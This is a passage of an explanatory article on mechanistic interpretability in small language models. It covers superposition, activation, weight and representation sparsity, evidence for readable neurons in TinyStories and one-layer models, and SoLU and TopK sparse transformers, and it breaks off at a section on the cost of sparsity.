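# Sparse, readable neurons in small language models, and what small-model interpretability says about large models

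## What is a sparse, readable neuron, and why look for one in a small model?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network produces its output from the numbers inside it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. In a language model, the natural place to start is the neuron, a single computing unit. If each neuron did one recognisable job, such as firing on past-tense verbs, a person could read through the model much like a parts list. Most neurons in ordinary language models don't have one recognisable job, but several groups have reported readable neurons and connections in small models, some trained in the ordinary way and others trained specifically to produce them. Judging those reports requires knowing what a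 neuron is, why its activity might mean anything, and what "sparse" refers to, since researchers use the word for several different things.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token from the earlier ones. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result from the vector and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

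Each layer has two parts. The attention block moves information from one token position to another. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately, and the MLP blocks together hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The neurons are the units in the hidden layer of this block. Leaving aside a rescaling step, neuron *i* computes

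aᵢ = ReLU(kᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where x is the residual stream, kᵢ holds the neuron's input weights and bᵢ is a constant. ReLU is the simplest common nonlinearity: it keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. (Many models use GELU, a smoother curve of similar shape.) The result aᵢ is the neuron's activation. The block then multiplies a fixed output vector vᵢ by that activation and adds the product to the stream. So a neuron has an input pattern that makes it fire and an output that it writes when it does. A block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

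The nonlinearity is the reason to expect single neurons to be meaningful. Layers read from the residual stream and write to it through linear maps, so one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that touches it to compensate, and get a model that behaves identically even though every coordinate holds a different number. No coordinate in the residual stream is therefore more likely to be meaningful than any other direction. This rotation doesn't work inside the MLP block, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. If one rotates the values before the ReLU, it clips different quantities and the model computes something else. This makes the neurons' axes special, and they are called a privileged basis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a privileged basis as a minimal condition, which encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee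 that they will.

In practice, some axes of the residual stream stand out, although the rotation argument suggests they should be arbitrary. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a 200-million-parameter model with a 1,280-dimensional stream and found 20 to 60 coordinates with abnormally large values in a typical layer. They ruled out the rescaling step and rounding error as causes, and tentatively attributed the large values to Adam, a standard training algorithm that adjusts each weight on its own scale. An axis can therefore stand out as a by-product of training, so a prominent axis may not have a readable meaning.

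### Features that share neurons

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses "feature" to mean a property of the input that most people would recognise, such as the text being in French or a token belonging to a piece of Python code. A neuron is monosemantic if it fires for exactly one feature and polysemantic if it fires for several unrelated ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a polysemantic neuron, in a one-layer model with 512 neurons, that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

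Whether a neuron represents one feature or several depends on what counts as a feature. A neuron that fires only on French nouns might represent a single feature or a combination of two. *Toy Models of Superposition* considers three definitions. The first counts any function of the input, which includes mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties people understand, which excludes any that a model discovers before we do. Elhage and colleagues preferred the third, under which a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. It is also awkward for comparing small and large models, because it assumes that neurons come closer to representing single features as models grow, which the second definition leaves open.

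The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction that overlaps with the others.

A model can store three features in two dimensions by giving each feature an arrow of length one, with 120 degrees between any two arrows. It stores the active features as the sum of their arrows, and reads a feature back by measuring how far that sum points along the feature's arrow. Any two arrows overlap by cos 120° = −0.5, so an active feature produces a false reading of −0.5 for each of the other two. A ReLU sets these negative readings to zero.

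| Active features | Readings for 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1 at full strength, 2 at 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Recovery is perfect when one feature is active. Errors occur only when two or more are active together: both readings shrink, a strong feature can reduce a weak one's reading to zero, and three equal features cancel completely. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of two or more at once is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. Giving two features an axis each and dropping the third causes an error on 5% of inputs. The triangle is therefore the better choice when features are rare. With every active feature at full strength, its average squared error is about 0.004, compared with 0.05 for dropping a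 feature. If each feature is active half the time, two or more coincide on half of all inputs, and the triangle becomes the worse choice, with an error of 0.56 compared with 0.50.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training produces such arrangements by itself. They trained very small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them, and varied how often the features occurred. When the features were frequent, the networks kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, arranged in opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. Storing extra features never helped in networks without the ReLU.

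Representing more features than there are units makes the units harder to read. Suppose the first arrow in the example lies along the first axis. The other two arrows then have a component of −0.5 on that axis, and +0.87 and −0.87 on the second. The first unit changes with all three features and the second with two of them, so neither unit belongs to one feature. Real MLP neurons cannot go below zero after a ReLU, which changes the geometry, but having too few dimensions has the same effect.

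### Kinds of sparsity

The following three kinds of sparsity are properties of a model, unlike the rarity of features in text, which is a property of the data. A model can have one kind without the others.

**Activation sparsity** means that few neurons are active on any one input. A designer can impose it, for instance, by keeping only the largest few activations in each MLP block and zeroing the rest. It limits how many neurons one must consider at a time, but a neuron that seldom fires may still fire for unrelated reasons. Bricken and colleagues allowed only one neuron to be active at a time and still found polysemantic neurons. They explain this with an example in which every input contains one of four equally common features, each feature determines a different next token, and the model has one on-off neuron. If the neuron fires for feature A alone, the model can predict the next token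 with certainty in a quarter of cases and must split its probability evenly among three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for A or B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Next-token training therefore favors the neuron that fires for two features, although nothing is in superposition. The example has fewer neurons than features, and experiments are needed to find out how strongly training favors such neurons when neurons are plentiful.

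**Weight sparsity** means that most of a model's weights are exactly zero. Each neuron then has few inputs and outputs, so a person can trace its connections. The forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls this a very straightforward way to be sure that the connections are sparse, but adds that such models are very expensive to train. Traceable connections don't guarantee that a neuron has a clear meaning, because even a neuron with only three inputs may combine three unrelated things. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found explanations for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models, but for almost none in dense models, which have no sparsity constraint. These explanations cover when a weight matters, not everything it does.

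**Representation sparsity** means that one can read a given feature from only a few neurons. Gurnee and colleagues measured it with k-sparse probes, simple classifiers that must detect a labelled feature from the activations of at most *k* neurons. When *k* = 1 is enough, a single neuron carries the feature, but that neuron may also carry many other features that the test data left out. In their example, if the data for a politician probe contain only politicians' names and random tokens, the probe cannot distinguish a neuron for politicians from a neuron for people in general.

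Readability is therefore a separate finding that researchers must establish for each model by examining what makes its neurons fire and what happens when they do.

### Looking past the neuron

Researchers mostly build sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because polysemantic neurons are hard to read. An SAE is a separate network that learns to approximate a model's activations x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, where each dᵢ is a learned direction and most of the strengths fᵢ(x) are zero on any given input. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries for the 512 neurons they studied. An entry is usually a direction across many neurons, so a readable dictionary is not evidence that the neurons themselves are readable.

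A circuit is a small part of a model that is enough to carry out one task. Researchers usually find and test circuits by ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with zero, or with its average over many texts, and seeing what changes. Faithfulness is how closely a circuit or an explanation matches what the whole model does. Studies measure it differently, so scores from two papers are seldom comparable. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) divide the probability that the circuit alone gives a token by the probability that the full model gives it. Their five-layer model, with 8,192 neurons per layer, completes "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat" at a probability of 0.98. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.95 would give "eat" a probability of about 0.93 with every other neuron set to zero. They also run the reverse test,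 which zeroes the circuit and keeps the rest. If the model still makes the same prediction, it has another way to reach the answer, and the circuit is only part of the explanation.

These tests matter because a neuron can have a tidy description and no influence on the output. Readable and faithful are different virtues.

### Why small models, and what to expect of them

Small models are appealing partly because one person can look at every neuron. A TinyStories model with one million parameters, from a family trained on short synthetic children's stories, has eight layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream. With the usual four neurons per stream dimension in each layer, it has 2,048 neurons. Elhage and colleagues argued in 2021 for starting with the simplest possible models and working upwards. Their own models had at most two layers and no MLP blocks. They wrote that the clearest way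 forward on MLPs would need individually interpretable neurons, which they had had little success finding.

Whether a small model is a good place to find them is less obvious, because theory pulls in two directions.

A small model has fewer neurons to share among its features, which favours superposition. When many directions share few dimensions, some of them must overlap. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses the result that among *n* arrows of length one in *m* dimensions, the largest overlap is at least √((n − m) / (m(n − 1))). For three arrows in two dimensions this gives 0.5, so no arrangement does better than the triangle. When *n* is far larger than *m*, the lower bound approaches 1/√m, which is about 0.125 for a 64-dimensional stream and 0.016 for one with 4,096 dimensions. Liu and colleagues also found strong superposition in four families of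 open models. Their analysis concerns the width of the stream, not the neurons of the MLP block, so it supports the expectation of more superposition in small models' neurons only by analogy.

A small model that learns from simple text, however, has fewer features to store. For *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) had larger models write stories from a list of about 1,500 basic words, so that the text would keep grammar and simple reasoning while leaving out most facts about the world. Ordinary web text has a huge number of rare features. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models store information about people who are only modestly well known, whose names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens. Superposition causes little interference between features this rare. Without them, a small model may have enough neurons to give each feature its own, which would fit Eldan and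 Li's preliminary report that their smallest models have readable neurons.

Readability should therefore depend on the number of features worth storing relative to the number of neurons, and model size sets only the number of neurons. In the toy networks, as long as features remained in good supply, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features learned rather than making them cleaner. By the same reasoning, a small model trained on web text has few neurons but still has many features worth storing. Eldan and Li compared a story model with GPT-2 XL, which differs in both size and training text, so either could explain any difference in readability.

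The models involved cover an enormous range of sizes. A small model, for present purposes, has at most a few hundred million parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| TinyStories models | 1 million to 33 million | Synthetic children's stories |
| GPT-2 small | about 125 million | Web pages |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | Web pages |
| Pythia family | 70 million to 12 billion | The Pile, a large mixed collection |
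| Llama 8B | 8 billion | Web-scale text and code |
| Frontier models | Mostly undisclosed; the largest open-weight models exceed 1 trillion | Web-scale text, code and other data |

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. A model with one trillion parameters is about 8,000 times the size of GPT-2 small and 30,000 times the size of the largest TinyStories model in the table.

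The first question is whether small models contain sparse, readable neurons and connections, either after ordinary training or after training that encourages them. The second is whether what researchers learn from a small model holds for models thousands of times larger. A yes to one does not settle the other. Readable neurons in a model trained on stories might exist only because the stories are simple, and disappear when the training text is more varied. A small model full of unreadable neurons could still be a good guide to larger models if its mechanisms recur in them or if the methods that untangle it also work on them.

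## Do readable neurons appear in small models trained in the ordinary way?

The best-known evidence that they do comes from a short section of the TinyStories paper. Eldan and Li ran 20 stories, about 8,000 tokens, through their one-million-parameter model and recorded how strongly neurons fired on each token. For a given neuron, they highlighted the tokens with the highest activations and looked for something those tokens had in common.

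Eldan and Li present four of the model's 2,048 neurons. Two are the first two neurons in the seventh of the eight layers. One fires on pronouns that are the subject of a sentence, and the other fires on the action in a sentence. The third is the first neuron in the sixth layer, which fires on adjectives. Picking the first neuron in a layer is effectively arbitrary, because reordering a layer's neurons along with their weights leaves the model unchanged. They chose the fourth neuron because it had the largest activation on any token, and concluded that it seems to identify the first appearance of a story's protagonist.

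Such descriptions are hard to check. All five example sentences for the protagonist neuron contain the word "named", as in "a girl named Amy" or "a little frog named Freddy". A neuron that fires on whatever name follows "named" would produce the same five examples. To tell the two readings apart, one would need to test the neuron on a story that introduces its hero without that word, or one that uses it for a minor character, but Eldan and Li report no such test.

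For comparison, the paper also examined two neurons in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and found no apparent role for either. This is a very small sample. If three readable and two unreadable neurons were randomly assigned, three to the small model and two to GPT-2 XL, this split would occur one time in ten. The neurons also came from different depths, near the end of the small model but about a quarter of the way through GPT-2 XL. And the 20 stories used to test them resembled only the small model's training text. If a GPT-2 XL neuron fires on court rulings, for example, it would have nothing to respond to in children's stories, and its top tokens there would look like noise.

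Eldan and Li also examined attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention block that determine which earlier tokens it draws information from. They used a one-layer, 21-million-parameter model with a 1,024-dimensional residual stream and 16 heads, and a single short story about Lucy, Tom and a lost banana. Several heads attend to tokens a fixed distance back, and the distance differs between heads. Others attend according to content. In one head, every "the" and "a" attends to "banana"; in another, these words attend to "park"; in a third, most words attend to the names. These patterns are clear, but their function is less clear. In the "banana" head, the "the" in "the park" also attends to "banana", yet the model still wrote "park".

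Eldan and Li call all of this evidence preliminary and say it needs much more work. Later writers have sometimes been less careful with it.

### How a neuron can look more readable than it is

Hand-picking which neurons to show is the simpler of two common errors. If only 5% of the neurons in the one-million-parameter model were readable, there would still be about 100 of them, enough to fill many figures. Hand-picked examples therefore prove that readable neurons exist, but not how common they are. Taking the first three neurons in a layer avoids this problem, but three is a small sample. Even if only 37% of the model's neurons looked readable, all three would look readable about one time in twenty.

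*Darkness Visible* (2026) identifies 27 neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small (about 125 million parameters) that a person can read individually. They make up less than 1% of the layer's 3,072 neurons. The paper's explanation is that these neurons route information, while the entangled ones encode content. Even if that is right, we can learn little about the typical neuron from these 27.

The other error is to read only the strongest activations. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, encountered it while looking for meaningful neurons in BERT-base, a model of about 110 million parameters that produces a vector for a whole sentence. They used "neuron" to mean one of the 768 coordinates of that final vector, which is closer to a coordinate of the residual stream than to an MLP neuron. They took 624,712 sentences from four collections and listed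 the ten that scored highest on a given coordinate.

For coordinate 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about what particular songs mean. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages opened with the date of an event, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had looked at only one collection would have described the coordinate confidently and wrongly.

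In a more systematic test, two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was top-scoring or random. Both found a pattern for 80% of 25 randomly selected coordinates, compared with 14% of the random sets. They also found patterns for 82% of 33 random directions, so the result is not good evidence that coordinates are especially readable. Across the four collections, each coordinate showed 2.5 different patterns on average.

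Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to geometry. Similar sentences lie close together in BERT's vector space, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection occupies its own region, so these sentences form a different cluster in each. Annotators also varied in how readily they saw patterns, with one finding 1.6 per direction and another 0.56. Some directions did have a stable meaning. For 1.9% of coordinate-word pairs, the word became steadily more common or steadily less common as the activation rose in all four collections, which is far more often than chance would produce. Within a single collection, the figure was 23% to 30%.

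BERT's final vector has no privileged basis of the kind that a ReLU creates, so it isn't surprising that its coordinates did no better than random directions. MLP neurons might do better. But the experiment shows that a pattern among a unit's top examples is weak evidence that the unit has one meaning.

The objection about narrow collections matters less for the TinyStories result, because the model was trained only on stories and its neurons were not meant to work on any other kind of text. The objection about strong activations applies in full. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic until one examines their weaker activations. Even one of their cleanest dictionary entries, which fires on Arabic script, looks more selective in its top examples than it is. When the entry is barely active, only 25% of the tokens are Arabic, compared with 98% above an activation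 of 5.

### A one-layer model, rated blind

Bricken and colleagues designed their own rating to avoid both errors. Their model has one layer, 512 neurons, a 128-dimensional residual stream, and roughly 200,000 parameters, not counting the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back. They trained it in the ordinary way on 100 billion tokens of the Pile.

Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, scored a random set of neurons and dictionary entries without knowing which was which. For each one, he saw examples from the whole range of its activity, divided into 11 equal intervals between zero and its maximum. He formed a hypothesis about what the unit represents and rated the following:

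| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the hypothesis | 0–3 |
| How well the tokens that activate the unit fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the unit's effect on the next-token prediction fits it | 0–3 |
| How specific the hypothesis is | 0–3 |

A unit earned one more point if some of its effects on the prediction didn't fit but were clearly weaker than those that did. A unit whose effects all fit could not earn this point, so the maximum total was 14. Jermyn rated 412 intervals from 162 neurons and dictionary entries.

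The median score was 12 for the dictionary entries and 0 for the neurons, which means he couldn't form a hypothesis about a typical neuron. Strict criteria don't explain a score that low, since a neuron with a clear trigger but a muddled effect on the output could still have scored 11. Using a single rater who is also an author is a weakness, though the blinding helps and automated tests support his ratings. In one test, the language model Claude judged from a written description of a unit whether the unit makes a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for dictionary entries and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

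Two neurons illustrate the mixing. The neuron whose activity most resembles that of the Arabic entry responds to many non-English languages, and Arabic is only a small part of what activates it. Another responds to base64, a way of writing binary data as text, but also to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. Bricken and colleagues suggest that languages are well suited to sharing a neuron because a passage is rarely in two languages at once, so they seldom interfere with each other.

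The other part of the explanation is that the model has only 512 neurons, too few for each feature to have its own. As the team enlarged its dictionaries, it kept finding rarer features, including a sequence of entries that seems to store a stock phrase from software licences. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside the team, repeated the work on another one-layer model. He found that a single neuron accounted well for 4% of the dictionary entries, and two to ten neurons for another 4%. The remaining 92% were spread over many neurons.

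So a model can be tiny and still have mostly unreadable neurons. This one has 512 neurons, fewer than the 2,048 in the smallest TinyStories model, and the obvious difference between them is the training text. But the measurements also differed. Eldan and Li looked at the tokens that activated each neuron most, while Bricken and colleagues looked at the whole range of activations. A fair comparison would use the same blind rating for random neurons from both models.

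### When a feature gets its own neuron

The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues show how the training text could make this difference. The experimenters set each feature's frequency and its importance, or how heavily the training loss penalises errors on it.

In the simplest case, two features compete for one dimension. The network can store one and drop the other, or store both in opposite directions. Suppose that each feature is active with probability *p*, independently of the other, with a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first has importance 1 and the second has importance *I*, which is at most 1. If the network drops the second feature and always guesses its average, the expected loss is

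I (p/3 − p²/4)

If it shares the dimension, it stores the difference x₁ − x₂, reads a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second. This is exact unless both are active, when each reading falls short by the smaller of the two strengths. The expected loss is then

(1 + I) p²/6

Sharing is better when *p* is below 4I/(2 + 5I). This threshold is about 57% for equally important features and 16% if one feature is ten times as important as the other. Above the threshold, it is better for the dimension to represent only the more important feature. Adding a constant to the shared readings would move these thresholds slightly. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each combination of rarity and importance and found the same kind of abrupt switch between the arrangements.

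They also put a ReLU on the hidden layer, which creates a privileged basis, so each hidden dimension can be treated as a neuron. These networks had five neurons for ten features, with each feature three quarters as important as the one before. The best of 1,000 training runs at each setting gave the following arrangements.

| How often each feature is active | Neurons with one feature | Neurons that share features |
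|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | None |
| 20% to 50% | 3 | 2, holding three features |
| 15% | 2 | 3, holding five features |
| 12% | 1 | 4, holding six features |
| 5% to 8% | None | 5, holding eight features |
| 4% or less | None | 5, with each feature stored as a pair of neurons |

In the last row, the network has run out of room in a neat way, since five neurons form exactly ten pairs.

Elhage and colleagues then trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, which takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. With three features and six neurons, every feature had its own two neurons. With 100 features and 40 neurons, the neurons were still monosemantic when each feature was active 30% of the time. A few became slightly polysemantic at 10%, and by 0.1% all were highly polysemantic. Between these frequencies, the most important features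 tended to keep their own neurons, while a minority of neurons represented many of the unimportant ones.

A feature therefore gets its own neuron when it is common, when it matters much more than the features it competes with, or when it competes with few others. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the Pile, near the bottom of the range Elhage and colleagues tested, and it has no neuron of its own in the one-layer model. Subject pronouns, verbs and adjectives are very common in children's stories, so we would expect them to have dedicated neurons based on the toy results. The protagonist neuron is harder to explain this way. A protagonist first appears once per story, or about one token in 400 in Eldan and Li's sample, so the feature would have to be unusually important or face little competition. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over from their networks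 to real ones, and the exact percentages surely don't.

### Newer measurements on story models

*Self-Ablating Transformers* (Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues, 2025) scores every neuron in an ordinary story model, whereas Eldan and Li gave only four examples. The paper tests a training method that pushes a model to rely on few neurons at a time, and compares the result with an ordinary TinyStories model of three million parameters and eight layers. The language model GPT-4o mini wrote a description of each neuron, then used it to predict the neuron's activations on new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is perfect and 0 means that the description doesn't help.

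The ordinary model's neurons scored 0.41 on average, compared with 0.46 for the one specially trained model that the team scored this way. A score of 0.41 means that a description accounts for about a sixth of the variation in a neuron's activity. The typical neuron in this model is therefore easier to read than those in the one-layer Pile model seemed to be, but a one-line description still misses most of what it does.

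Even 0.41 may be too high. OpenAI researchers developed the scoring method, and they tested descriptions on a mixture of each neuron's top examples and random text. Bricken and colleagues objected that for units that rarely fire, this mainly tests whether a description separates strong activity from none, which brings back the problem of relying on top examples. They sampled the whole range of activity for their own automated scores, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

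Ferrao and colleagues also counted how many types of token each neuron responds to. In the ordinary model, the average was between six and eight in every layer. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that most neurons have one grammatical role, although a few neurons could easily have a single role without changing the average much. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense five-layer baseline on the same stories, but its AutoInterp scores are mainly useful for comparison with those of the sparse models it was built to match.

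Some of the readability may come from the stories themselves. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, found that 59% of TinyStories texts contain the phrase "once upon a time" and 17% contain "a little girl named". They generated a more varied collection, SimpleStories, in which the most common four-word phrase appears in 7% of texts.

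To see whether repetition affects a model's weights, they trained two one-layer models with eight million parameters each, one on TinyStories and one on SimpleStories. Both models use bilinear MLPs, which multiply two linear functions of the input instead of applying a ReLU. This lets researchers calculate directly from the weights how strongly each token promotes each possible next token. In the TinyStories model, the strongest link was from the start of a text to "once", and the link from "once" to "upon" ranked 70th among about 10 million. Stray characters left in the dataset by mistake were involved in 6% to 10% of the unusually strong links. The SimpleStories model had fewer strong links between whole words, and they were spread more evenly.

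Finke and colleagues measured links between tokens and did not rate neurons, so we can't tell from their result whether neurons are more readable in one model than in the other. The result does make the narrower reading of the protagonist neuron more plausible. In a collection this formulaic, a model can do well by learning that a name follows "named", and a person looking at the neuron's top examples would think it had learned how stories begin.

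Neurons may also be worth studying even when most of them can't be described briefly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control a language model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement, and that neurons gave as sparse a basis as SAEs did. This required no special training. However, the result concerns how few neurons a task depends on, and any of those neurons may well have other functions in other sentences.

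## Does forcing few neurons to fire make each one readable?

Developers who want readable neurons can set most of a model's weights to zero during training, as in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), or train it on labelled concepts. A simpler option is to limit how many neurons fire at once, in the hope that each one will specialise.

### Softmax linear units

An early attempt used a soft limit. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function, GELU, with one they call SoLU:

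SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the list of raw inputs to all the neurons in a block. Softmax turns x into positive weights that sum to 1, with most of the weight on the largest entries. The function multiplies each input by its weight, so strong neurons suppress weak ones. For example, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). The function also shrinks features that are spread across several neurons. An input of (4, 0, 0, 0) comes out as about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (2, 2, 2, 2), which has the same vector length, comes out as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter of that length.

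SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much more readable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. The team recovered the lost performance by adding LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their standard deviation. With LayerNorm, models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed about as well as ordinary models within 5% of their size.

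To measure readability, some of the paper's authors rated random neurons from models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers, taking 60 from each SoLU model and 60 from each ordinary one. They didn't know which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they spent a minute or two on about 20 passages that made it fire strongly, and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. In the models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU had a share about halfway between those of the ordinary and SoLU models, so SoLU itself may account for only part of the gain.

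In the 64-layer model, which has 50 billion parameters, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in a model this large may represent subtler ideas that take longer than two minutes to recognise. The sample of 60 neurons per model is also too small to rule out either no gain or a gain as large as in the smaller models, since the 95% interval runs from about −8 to +26 percentage points.

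A bigger problem is that LayerNorm can undo some of what SoLU does. Suppose a feature produces the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) across four neurons. SoLU shrinks it to about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), and LayerNorm then restores (1, −1, 1, −1). A feature without its own neuron can therefore pass through SoLU as faint activity and regain its full size in LayerNorm.

Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of the body. One of them sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fit this description. After LayerNorm, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The check was informal and not blinded. The team concluded that SoLU makes some features easier to read but hides others, which may be harder to find than in an ordinary model. They also lost confidence in their rating method.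 In a note added later, they wrote that strong activations are probably a poor guide for designing models with monosemantic neurons.

### Eight neurons at a time

A hard cut-off closes this loophole, because it leaves nothing of the suppressed activations for a later step to enlarge. Korznikov and colleagues used one in their Sparse Transformer, a five-layer model with a 256-dimensional residual stream that they trained on TinyStories. Its MLP blocks compute

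MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

where V_in holds the neurons' input weights and V_out their output vectors. At each token, TopK keeps the K largest activations in the block and sets the rest to zero. Each block has 256 × M neurons. The team trained 35 models, one for every combination of seven widths (M = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64) and five limits (K = 8, 16, 32, 64 or none). All 35 started from the same random seed and saw the same 4.9 billion tokens in the same order. This makes them easy to compare, but it gives no idea of how much the results vary by chance.

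The main model has M = 32 and K = 8, so only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in a layer (about 0.1%) can fire on any token. It has roughly 22 million parameters, not counting the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back. With a limit this strict, some neurons stop firing altogether. Although the team reset nearly inactive neurons every 1,000 training steps, 3.5% of the main model's neurons still ended up dead. In a model twice as wide with the same limit, 23% did.

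The researchers scored 100 random neurons from the main model and from each of three dense models. GPT-4o mini described each neuron from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to sort 20 new examples, ten on which the neuron fired and ten on which it didn't. The AutoInterp score is the share it sorted correctly.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Active at once | AutoInterp score | 95% interval |
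|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | No limit | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The sparse model's neurons are clearly easier to describe. Guessing scores 0.5, and the sparse model gets 73% of the way from there to a perfect score, compared with 21% for the dense model with the same loss and 33% for the dense model with the same width. Width alone seems to help only a little, since the intervals for the two wider dense models overlap.

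The 35 models include a narrow, sparse one with 256 neurons per layer and a limit of 8, but the paper reports no AutoInterp score for it. A strict limit might achieve little in a block with too few neurons for its features, so the results show only that sparsity helps a wide model.

Experiments on chess support the same conclusion. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained eight-layer models with up to about 75 million parameters on written records of chess games. The board position at each move is known, so they could measure how well single neurons detect facts about it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Wider MLP blocks scored higher. The widest reached 0.53, while an SAE trained on a narrower model reached 0.45 with a similar total number of parameters. Limiting the number of active neurons usually raised the score further, especially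 in larger models. But the strictest limit wasn't always the best, and Yang and colleagues found it hard to identify the best limit.

Like the SoLU ratings, AutoInterp favours strong activations, both in the texts used to write the descriptions and in those used to test them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows how much this can affect the results. It compares neurons in Gemma 3 4B, an ordinary dense model with four billion parameters, with the units of transcoders, which are separate sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP block. The neurons were about as easy to tell apart as the transcoder units when judged on their strongest activations, but noticeably harder when the examples came from the whole range of activity.

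The Sparse Transformer has less of this problem, since TopK removes most weak activations from the model itself. Some remain, because the eight largest activations on a token may all be small. Korznikov and colleagues published examples of strong, medium and weak activity for 20 random neurons, and found a recognisable concept for every one. Some of these concepts fit the weak examples too. One neuron in the last layer fires on "sure" in phrases such as "made sure to always ask", and its weak examples include "made sure to double-check". Another neuron fires on the punctuation just before a surprise, as in "something they had never seen before: a dead bird", but at about a tenth of its peak it fires on words such as "that", "it" and "in", sometimes in sentences that contain no surprise.

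Readable neurons would be of limited use if each prediction depended on thousands of them, so the team also looked for circuits. They chose 16 prompts that the model completes with a probability of at least 80%. For 15 of them, a circuit of at most 50 neurons gave the expected word at least 95% of its original probability. The median size was 12 neurons. The circuit that predicts "eat" in the prompt about hungry Jack has 11 neurons. Some fire on the words "for", "something" and "to", others fire on a character's hunger, and those in the later layers promote "eat". When the researchers forced the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat" and "ate" became much less likely, and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely.

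At most 40 of the model's 40,960 neurons can fire on a token, so a ten-token prompt can involve no more than 400. A twelve-neuron circuit is therefore less selective than it would be if all 40,960 could fire. The paper gives no circuit sizes for the dense models, so it is hard to tell how much the sparsity helped. Some of the circuits also do badly in the reverse test, where their neurons are set to zero. Three neurons are enough to predict that a girl who has brushed her hair looks in the "mirror", but the word keeps 91% of its probability without them.

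### What the sparsity costs

Korznikov and colleagues found that a simple formula fits the final loss of their models fairly well:

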